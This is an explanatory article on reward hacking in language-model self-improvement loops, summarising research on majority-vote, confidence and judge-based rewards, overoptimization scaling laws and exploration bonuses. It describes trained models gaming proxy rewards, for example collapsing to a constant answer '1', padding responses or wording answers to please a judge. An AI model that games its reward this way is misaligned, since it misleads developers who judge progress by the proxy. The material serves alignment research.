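# Reward hacking in self-improvement loops: how models exploit verifiers and judges without external grounding

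## Self-improvement loops and external grounding

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a batch of tasks, an automatic procedure scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat this cycle, often for hundreds of rounds, with little or no human involvement between rounds. They use these loops partly because human labels are expensive, and partly because fewer people can supply correct answers to train on as models approach expert level in a field.

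The true reward in a self-improvement loop is what its designers want, such as correct mathematics, working code or sound advice, whether or not anyone measures it. The loop computes a proxy reward, such as a pass from a test program or a high mark from another model. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls. It requires no intent to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scores well. A loop has external grounding if it takes in some signal about correctness that the model neither produces nor influences.

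### One turn of the loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides each turn of the loop into generation, verification and update. The policy generates several responses to each task, and a verifier scores them. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a response, such as a program or a model. The update shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well, and the next turn starts from the updated policy. In a typical set-up, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 16 mathematics problems per turn, generated 32 solutions to each with a 7-billion-parameter model, and updated the model on the results.

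The simplest update throws away the rejected responses and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses the rejects. It raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, a measure of how much better the response scored than expected. One popular algorithm, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the expectation from the other responses to the same prompt:

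Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight responses, giving those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight responses or none of them, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on the policy.

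*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". A rare verifier error on a difficult task therefore reinforces a response more strongly than a common success on an easier task does. If all eight responses to a task are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, which is higher than either correct response received in the first example.

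Most loops also include a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form: multiply each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the accepted responses to a prompt begin with 20% of the probability, they end with 40% at β = 1, with 65% at β = 0.5 and with more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

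The penalty applies equally to movement towards right answers and towards wrong ones that the verifier accepts, so it slows both. The iterative version of the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of every iteration, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each iteration but not in total. With β = 1 and a reset before each round, three rounds of full optimisation raise the share of responses the verifier accepts from 20% to 40%, then 65%, then 83%.

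### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than one that cleans the other two rooms (1 versus 0), but a lower true reward (1 versus 2).

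Consider a cleaning robot whose true reward is one point for each room it cleans, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a proxy that leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, the proxy is safe, because a policy with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while one that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, so practically every proxy for them is hackable in this sense.

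That result is strong, but it relies on a strict definition, which Skalse and colleagues themselves call conservative. The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists but leaves open whether training would ever move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. It requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate on the behaviour of some base policy, and counts as hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a self-improvement loop, this definition misses runs where the true reward stalls while the proxy climbs, even though such runs waste training and mislead anyone who judges progress by the proxy.

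The gap between a displayed reward and a hidden one is easy to see when researchers can compute both. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds that displayed one reward and hid another. In a world whose shorter path crosses a hazardous area, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the displayed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts did not describe the goal, so some of that gap may come from the model not knowing the task. But when the researchers trained smaller models directly on the displayed reward, that reward rose and the hidden one did not rise with it.

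The best-known measurements of the whole curve come from an earlier setting, in which companies trained chat models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford human judgments at every stage, so they let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model play the human. It labelled pairs of responses, and on those labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

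d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the data to n = 60,000. They also found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. The policy settled sooner on the same curve, with no better gold score at any given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

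A later study ties the height of the curve to the amount of outside information behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the true gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of outside comparisons used to build the proxy, σ the spread of true reward among responses, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Square-root growth in log M also fitted their experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Optimisation beyond K ≈ log(pM) has nothing left to draw on. The logarithm is unforgiving, too: to double the ceiling a developer needs roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

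With no outside comparisons, M = 0 and the ceiling is zero. The proof rules out self-improvement in this case only for a "reward-blind" starting policy, one whose choices are unrelated to which responses are good. A pretrained language model is not reward-blind, because training on a large amount of text often makes it more likely to write a right answer than any particular wrong one.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

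The main reason to expect a self-improvement loop to work is that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but a minute to check. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this difference using complexity theory. Finding a language model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no efficient method is known, while computing the likelihood of a given response is easy.

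Song and colleagues quantified this idea as the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the policy's responses after the verifier filters them minus the accuracy before. If 40% of a policy's responses to a problem are right, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 32 right and 18 wrong responses out of 100 pass. Accuracy among the accepted responses is 64%, so the gap is 24 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the verifier accepted right and wrong responses at the same rate, however low that rate was.

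A loop can benefit from the gap only if the policy's responses vary in quality, the verifier can distinguish better responses from worse ones to some degree, and the update reproduces the filtered distribution faithfully. Suppose the update in the example does this perfectly, and the verifier always returns the same verdict on the same response. In the next round, the verifier accepts every response. The proxy reward has risen from 50% to 100% and accuracy from 40% to 64%, but progress stops there because the verifier accepts all the remaining wrong responses. A second round of the same kind can only shift probability among accepted responses, and the reward doesn't favour the correct ones.

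Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from models of several families, had models grade the responses, and found that the generation-verification gap fell to zero within a few rounds of iteration. The gap lasted no longer in larger models, and the responses became less varied over the rounds. Some small models, including Llama-2 7B and two Qwen models with half a billion parameters, started with no positive gap under nearly any grading method, even though they solved a fair number of problems. Under the better grading methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute. Most models could not improve themselves at retrieving facts, as one would expect, since a model that cannot recall a date has little to check a proposed date against.

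### Whether a closed loop can learn anything

A gap that closes after a few rounds raises the question of where the improvement came from. According to one line of argument, a loop without outside signals cannot gain any information about which answers are right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give a compact version. Let X be the capability the model should acquire; for a set of mathematics problems one can picture the answer key. Let Pₜ be the model's parameters after round t. The mutual information I(Pₜ; X) measures how much a person who knew Pₜ would thereby know about X. The model generates training data from Pₜ, and training turns Pₜ and those data into Pₜ₊₁. If neither step draws on anything about X apart from what Pₜ already holds, the data-processing inequality applies, a standard theorem by which processing a signal cannot add information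 about something else:

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

The result holds for any training algorithm, but it assumes a closed loop, and a ground-truth check or a batch of outside data breaks that assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists the same exceptions, which are fresh human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier that is independent of the model's current state. It calls a loop without them "information-closed". Wang and colleagues also report a 15-round training run in which accuracy peaked at round 4 and then declined. That run is poor evidence for the inequality, though, because according to their implementation notes it checked answers against the true ones, so the loop was not closed.

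The usual reply accepts the theorem but disputes its importance. Huang and colleagues agree that self-training cannot add information the model lacks. But they argue that models contain "hidden knowledge", right answers that are hard to get by ordinary sampling, and that training makes these easy to produce. On this view, self-improvement is a computational problem rather than a statistical one. They drew 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. This was often more accurate than the model's ordinary word-by-word choice. Similarly, in *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning mostly promoted answers the model could already produce. It made the right answer win more often in a vote among the model's samples, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many samples was right.

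Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, question whether classical information theory provides the right measure. Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a theorem adds no information to the axioms. Real observers have limited computing power, so they can learn something new from the theorem. The researchers propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that such an observer can extract from data. By this measure, computation alone can create information. They add that epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness on a particular task. A model could therefore learn a lot of structure from its own mistakes without improving at the task.

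Both sides are right, but the inequality concerns mutual information and the hidden-knowledge reply concerns accuracy. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly carries as much information about the answer key as one that answers them all correctly, because anyone who knew the answers were reversed could recover the key. Accuracy can therefore rise or collapse with no change in information, so improvement is possible but not guaranteed. Huang and colleagues' method works where high confidence goes with correctness, but a closed loop has no way to identify the questions where it doesn't. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the sceptical side, arguing that a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, which has to stay meaningful while the system changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement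 in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that theory permits bounded self-refinement without new resources, but that open-ended improvement needs continued grounding or some ingredient that current architectures lack.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, relied on external grounding, though it is often cited as a counterexample. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random parameters and gave it no human games. After 700,000 training steps of self-play, it lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, the leading chess engine of 2016. Finzi and colleagues rightly cite it as proof that computation can create knowledge, but that knowledgeSTILL depended on the rules of chess, which determined the score of each game (−1, 0 or +1) and which the program could not change. That score was also what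 the designers wanted the program to maximize, so the proxy and the true reward were the same, as they are in few language-model tasks.

### Reward sources and the policy's influence

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes one step of self-improvement as a function of the current system, its recorded behaviour and a feedback term r. This feedback may come from the environment or from an internal signal such as self-confidence. Because r enters the update the same way in either case, any protection against hacking has to come from the source of r.

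He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide label-free rewards into intrinsic and external ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or an answer key decides the reward.) A program computes intrinsic rewards from the policy's own confidence or agreement with itself, while external rewards rest on text corpora, program execution or formal proof. This division is sound but coarse, and the sources can be ordered more finely, from those the policy influences most to those it influences least.

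| Source of reward | What settles the score | How the policy can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence | The probability the policy gives its own answer | By becoming more certain, right or wrong |
| Own vote | The most frequent answer among its samples | By giving the same answer every time |
| A judge | A language model that reads the response | By wording that the judge tends to accept |
| Self-written tests | A program that runs tests the policy wrote | By writing tests that are easy to pass |
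| Documents | Text that people wrote beforehand | By choosing what to ask about a passage |
| Program execution | Outside tests, run on the policy's code | By passing the tests without doing the task |
| Formal proof | The fixed rules of a proof checker | By proving a statement other than the intended one |
| Fresh human labels | People who work out the answer themselves | Hardly at all, if they answer before seeing its response |

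At the top of the table, the reward comes almost entirely from the policy itself. Shafayat et al. rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and after long training it gave almost the same final answer to every problem. Further down, part of the score depends on something the policy can't change, as when a loop draws its questions from a fixed collection of documents. He et al. expect the quality of external rewards to hold up as models grow more capable. This is reasonable for tools such as interpreters, which run a clever program as faithfully as a stupid one. It is less obvious for the tests or the theorem statement, which someone has to write and which may fail to capture the task.

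A source's rank can also depend on the details of the loop. A judge with frozen parameters belongs where the table puts it. If the judge is a copy of the policy and trains along with it, the loop can raise the reward by altering the judge, so the source moves up the table towards self-confidence. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a judge in training that had to infer its marking criteria from the conversation, without an outside rubric. Its judgments got worse even though the responses it evaluated stayed the same. Human labels are about as independent of the policy as a source can be when the person works out the answer alone. They are less independent when the person reads the policy's solution first and then decides whether it looks right, because a persuasive mistake may fool the person as it may fool a model judge.

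## Rewards for agreement and confidence

For many questions, a language model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so developers can get more reliable answers by asking the same question many times and keeping the most frequent reply. Majority-vote training rewards the model for answers that match this reply. It needs no answer key, second model or test program, so it is one of the cheapest self-improvement loops to build. It is also one of the most vulnerable to the model's own mistakes, because the model supplies both the answers and the standard for marking them.

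### Voting as a reward

Two groups published nearly the same method in 2025. Zuo and colleagues called theirs test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because the model can train on the very questions it has to answer. Shafayat and colleagues called theirs self-rewarded training. Each turn of the loop has five steps:

1. Sample n responses to each question from the current policy.
2. Read off the final answer of each response, leaving unreadable ones out of the vote.
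3. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, an answer that the loop treats as correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each response that ends in the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
5. Update the policy on these rewards and go on to the next batch of questions.

The vote adds no computing cost, since reinforcement learning with true labels typically samples 16 to 64 responses per question anyway.

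The reward for a response depends only on the other responses to the same question. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, and that answer wins the vote. Its average reward on the question is 0.6. If it instead answered "1" to every question, its average reward would be 1, the highest possible. A policy that solved every problem would also earn 1, so the reward does not favor it over the constant answer, which is far easier to learn because it takes no mathematics.

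Shafayat and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics, with 32 samples per question. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 17,398 from the harder DAPO set, mostly taken from a competition training site. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. At its peak, voting roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each training set. With MATH and AIME, it matched training on the true answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, it reached 75% of the accuracy achieved by training on the true answers.

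Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the run with true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the voting reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the base model. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. Training on MATH also collapsed when it went beyond two passes through the data. A developer with a few labelled problems could have stopped at the peak, but one who saw only the voting reward would have had reason to think training was going well.

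### How a majority takes over

He and colleagues derived how fast an answer that leads the vote takes over. They applied the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with its weights of exp(reward/β), to the voting reward. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. Responses with that answer get the weight e^(1/β), while all others keep the weight 1. The weights add up to p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p, so the majority's new share is

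p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

He and colleagues then repeat the calculation, starting each round from the previous round's new policy. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β) and reduces the probabilities of all other answers by a common factor.

Suppose β = 1, and a wrong answer starts with probability 0.40 and the right answer with 0.35. Over three rounds, the wrong answer rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93, while the right answer falls to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04. A group of 16 samples almost always contains the right answer at the start, but slightly less than half the time after three rounds. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the right answer would rise to 0.93 instead, because the formula favors whichever answer leads, regardless of correctness.

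Real updates move only part of the way to p′, because each is a single gradient step rather than a full optimisation. He et al. trained separately on each of four MATH problems, with 1,024 samples per step so that chance hardly affected the vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share was 12.7% at the first step, 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The other three followed similar curves, and the majority answer did not change on any of the four. They also proved that the share converges to 1, provided the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress.

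At the usual settings, the KL penalty is far too weak to prevent this. With β = 0.005, He and colleagues delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. Their formula suggests that this is because e^(1/β) is e^200 at that value, so almost complete agreement remains the best policy even if the penalty is always measured against the original model. Shafayat and colleagues used an even weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

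### Rewards for confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Other intrinsic rewards need no comparison because they score how certain the policy was while writing the response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities, and is zero when the model is certain of the next token. He et al. compared voting with four rewards built from these quantities, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DAPO problems.

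| Reward | Score for a response | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of its tokens | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of its tokens | Repetitive padding |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy at each token | Repetitive padding |
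| Self-certainty | The average KL divergence of the token probabilities from an even spread | Slow decline, after little gain |

Each reward's typical failure follows from its formula. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, however confident the model is. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so the policy learns to stop early. An average removes this length penalty but can reward padding. If a model adds 900 repeated, almost perfectly predictable tokens to a 100-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5, the average falls to about 0.05. The response then scores much better, although the added tokens contain no new mathematics. Voting depends only on the final answer, so it rewards neither brevity nor padding, but the model typically learns to give the same answer every time.

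The settings affected how soon training collapsed. When He and colleagues divided each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, training with voting collapsed within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards computed for an older version of the policy. Training also collapsed sooner when more samples were used in each vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted through the whole pass over the data with 8 or fewer. A larger sample gives a more reliable estimate of which answer the policy prefers, but that answer may be wrong.

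Even the most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000 steps, and He and colleagues conclude that all intrinsic rewards rise and then fall. Self-certainty stayed stable for a full pass of about 270 steps under every setting they tried, though with little improvement. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward in longer runs, training Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems, and performance eventually collapsed in every setting (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*).

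### Single problems and small sets

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems for 100 epochs, rewarding confidence in the form of low trajectory-level entropy. On 22 problems, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On two of the other three, a wrong answer became right, and on the third, a right answer became wrong. The result depended mostly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

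Training on one problem could also help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. It came to solve two problems it had not trained on. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the same two problems had turned from wrong to right in the first experiment, so sharpening was already known to help on them. It is still interesting that training on a different problem, with mostly wrong answers, had the same effect.

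Whether training with votes ends in reward hacking depends heavily on the number of problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, which used sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, 600 steps of training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. Three repeats with different random seeds gave the same contrast between 32 problems and 512. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon reaches agreement on each problem, so the advantages become zero and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, and the model can end the disagreement efficiently by learning one answer for all of them.

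Training on a small set of problems protects the model's general ability, but not its answers to those problems. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most frequent answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the most frequent answer was wrong on all of them, while agreement among the samples continued to rise. Accuracy on two outside sets of competition problems still improved somewhat. He and colleagues describe test-time training on small sets as a safe application, and in their experiments it did no general damage. But a user who wants answers to those particular problems is worse off, because disagreement among the samples might have revealed a doubtful answer before training, and after training the samples all give the same wrong answer.

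### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training often improves the accuracy of the majority answers, which would stay the same if training only strengthened the existing majority on each question. TTRL raised this accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites this result as evidence that researchers have been wrong to analyze training one question at a time. All questions share the model's parameters, and each update adds up the gradients (the parameter changes that would raise the reward fastest) from a whole batch. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

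Training on a wrong label may therefore do little harm even on the question it belongs to. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update based on votes would still raise the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch pushed the model in a useful direction.

To see when this works, compare the update from votes with the update that true answers would have given. The error can shorten the step, which acts like a lower learning rate, or it can turn the step in another direction. Wilson and colleagues call the sideways part misdirection. Its size R, relative to the correct update, is given by

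R² = ε · (sₑ²/s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. On a single question, sₑ is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the true gradient. Across questions, ρₑ measures how much the errors point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the true gradients. A value of 0 means that the errors or gradients are unrelated.

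Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what the researchers measured on questions where the majority was right. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.08 for a batch ten times larger, because more data averages the errors out. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients, the same increase in batch size only lowers R from 0.35 to 0.31, and no batch size can bring it below 0.30, because averaging doesn't remove the error the questions share.

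The errors in majority votes were almost unrelated, about as weakly aligned as the gradients of a random reward. After correcting for sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues found that the vote update and the true update pointed in the same direction in all five models they tested, within measurement error. When they deliberately flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the corrected cosine with the true update stayed at 1, meaning the same direction. When they flipped 20% by a common rule, targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

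This also helps explain why confidence is a riskier reward than agreement. A preference for confident wording applies to every question, so its errors add up. On the Qwen model used for these comparisons, a self-certainty reward had a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.997 for voting. Adjusting for response length raised the self-certainty cosine to 0.97 on Qwen, but the adjusted cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

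The argument explains the early gains from voting better than a question-by-question account, but an accurate direction at each step did not make training with votes equivalent to training with true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with votes and, in a separate run, for 20 steps with true answers. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with true answers. Most of the gain from voting came from the model giving its majority answer on the first attempt.

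### When voting works

Differences in training length explain much of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic results. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps with 256 questions per step, or 5,120 in all. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and reached their peak after 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Both groups therefore found good results over a similar amount of data, but only Shafayat and colleagues continued training beyond that. The shorter run showed early signs of trouble too. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, and the policy's entropy rose sharply after step 15. Over nine steps that the researchers examined closely, the errors in successive updates also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

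The constant answer fits this account because it is an error shared across questions. When the model makes a different mistake on each question, the mistakes tend to cancel out. Once the same answer starts winning votes on many questions, every update rewards it again, and larger batches cannot average it away. Nobody has yet tracked how errors align during a full collapse, so this link between the two sets of results is an inference.

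Difficulty also matters, because a model is more often wrong on hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems and saw no collapse in three passes. Accuracy reached about the same level as training on the full set with true answers. They could pick the easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most. Training was probably stable partly because the model had little left to learn, since the voting reward soon settled around 0.9.

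The choice of model makes at least as much difference. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that each model could solve in some but not all of 16 attempts. Even so, only models with extra training in mathematics improved under voting. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, made temporary gains on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps, as the policy moved towards a single output. Llama models did not improve at all.

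Rahman and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of voting. They replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, which is consistent with the view that training can succeed despite a high error rate. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems, which are probably rare in its training data.

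Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the steps a model writes down actually support its final answer. Llama models reached high training rewards quickly, but on mathematics the steps they wrote often did not justify their correct answers. This suggests that they were memorising answers. To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full worked reasoning before applying the voting reward. Voting then improved the model. Preparing it with only the final solutions did not help. Training on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains, but only in combination with the worked reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that preparation matters more than the details of the vote, though a language model graded faithfulness.

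He et al. measure how well prepared a model is by how long it takes to collapse. Their Model Collapse Step is the first training step at which reward accuracy, the share of responses on which the voting reward agrees with the true one, falls below 1%, which happens when nearly all samples agree on wrong answers. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains from ordinary training on true answers. OLMo-2-7B collapsed at step 34 and gained 0.4 percentage points on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed at step 383 and gained 17.1. With fast settings, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training runs.

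It is a useful predictor, but He et al. say that it needs no true labels, even though they define reward accuracy by comparing the vote with the answer key. The evidence on model size is also mixed. Qwen3-8B-Base outlasted Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this test, but in a separate comparison the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable longer than the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family.

A common suggestion for preventing collapse is to take the votes once from the original model and keep them as fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that this stabilised training at about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave far less of the correct update. The two findings are compatible, since weaker updates would also take longer to do damage. Fixed labels do not prevent collapse if the training responses are fixed too. When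 He and colleagues sampled 1,024 problems once and made 1,024 updates on the same responses, agreement reached 100% and accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero.

### Keeping minority answers alive

Even successful voting narrows the range of answers a model gives, and when the majority answer to a question is wrong, the right answer can disappear from the samples. One remedy is to add an exploration term to the training objective, meaning any term that keeps probability spread over several answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) derives how strong this term has to be. The analysis considers one question in isolation, with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often.

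With n possible answers, the policy almost always commits to one answer if c is below 1/n. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it always ends with an even spread, which is also useless. For ten answers, these thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. At c = 0.2, if the other nine answers are equally likely, a leading answer that starts above about 24% rises to 76%, and one that starts lower falls to 10%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, affects only how quickly the policy collapses.

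An even pull is impractical when the possible answers are unlimited, so Hwang and Hwang also analysed a bonus for rare answers. A response gets an extra −c·log(N/G), where G is the number of samples and N is how many of them share its answer. Consider a policy close to collapse, with G − 1 samples giving the leading answer and one giving another. The leading answer earns 1 from the vote plus a small bonus, −c·log((G − 1)/G). The lone answer earns nothing from the vote and a bonus of c·log G. Subtracting one from the other, the lone answer comes out ahead when

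c > 1 / log(G − 1)

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. It is about three times higher if the bonus is added after the algorithm divides the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, because the division enlarges the vote's contribution when nearly all the samples agree. The same bonus could therefore prevent collapse when added before the division but not after it.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's leading answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66% to 79% of the tracked problems after 200 steps. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, it had collapsed on at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division did not prevent collapse.

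| Share of problems solved | Voting alone | Voting with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 attempts | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, as chosen by a separate reward model | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available but lowered the accuracy of single attempts to barely above the 35.4% the model scored before training. When the separate reward model chose among 32 responses, the untrained model solved 60.3% of the problems, more than either trained version. The problems were deliberately chosen to be hard for voting, so these figures are a poor guide to typical performance, but they show that exploration mostly preserved abilities the model already had.

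This kind of exploration cannot correct a wrong majority by itself. Hwang and Hwang proved that, for a single question in isolation, any term that treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged, so the leading answer stays in the lead even if its probability changes. Shared parameters can reverse the order in practice, as the corrected majorities in Wilson and colleagues' experiments suggest. Reliable correction requires a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently.

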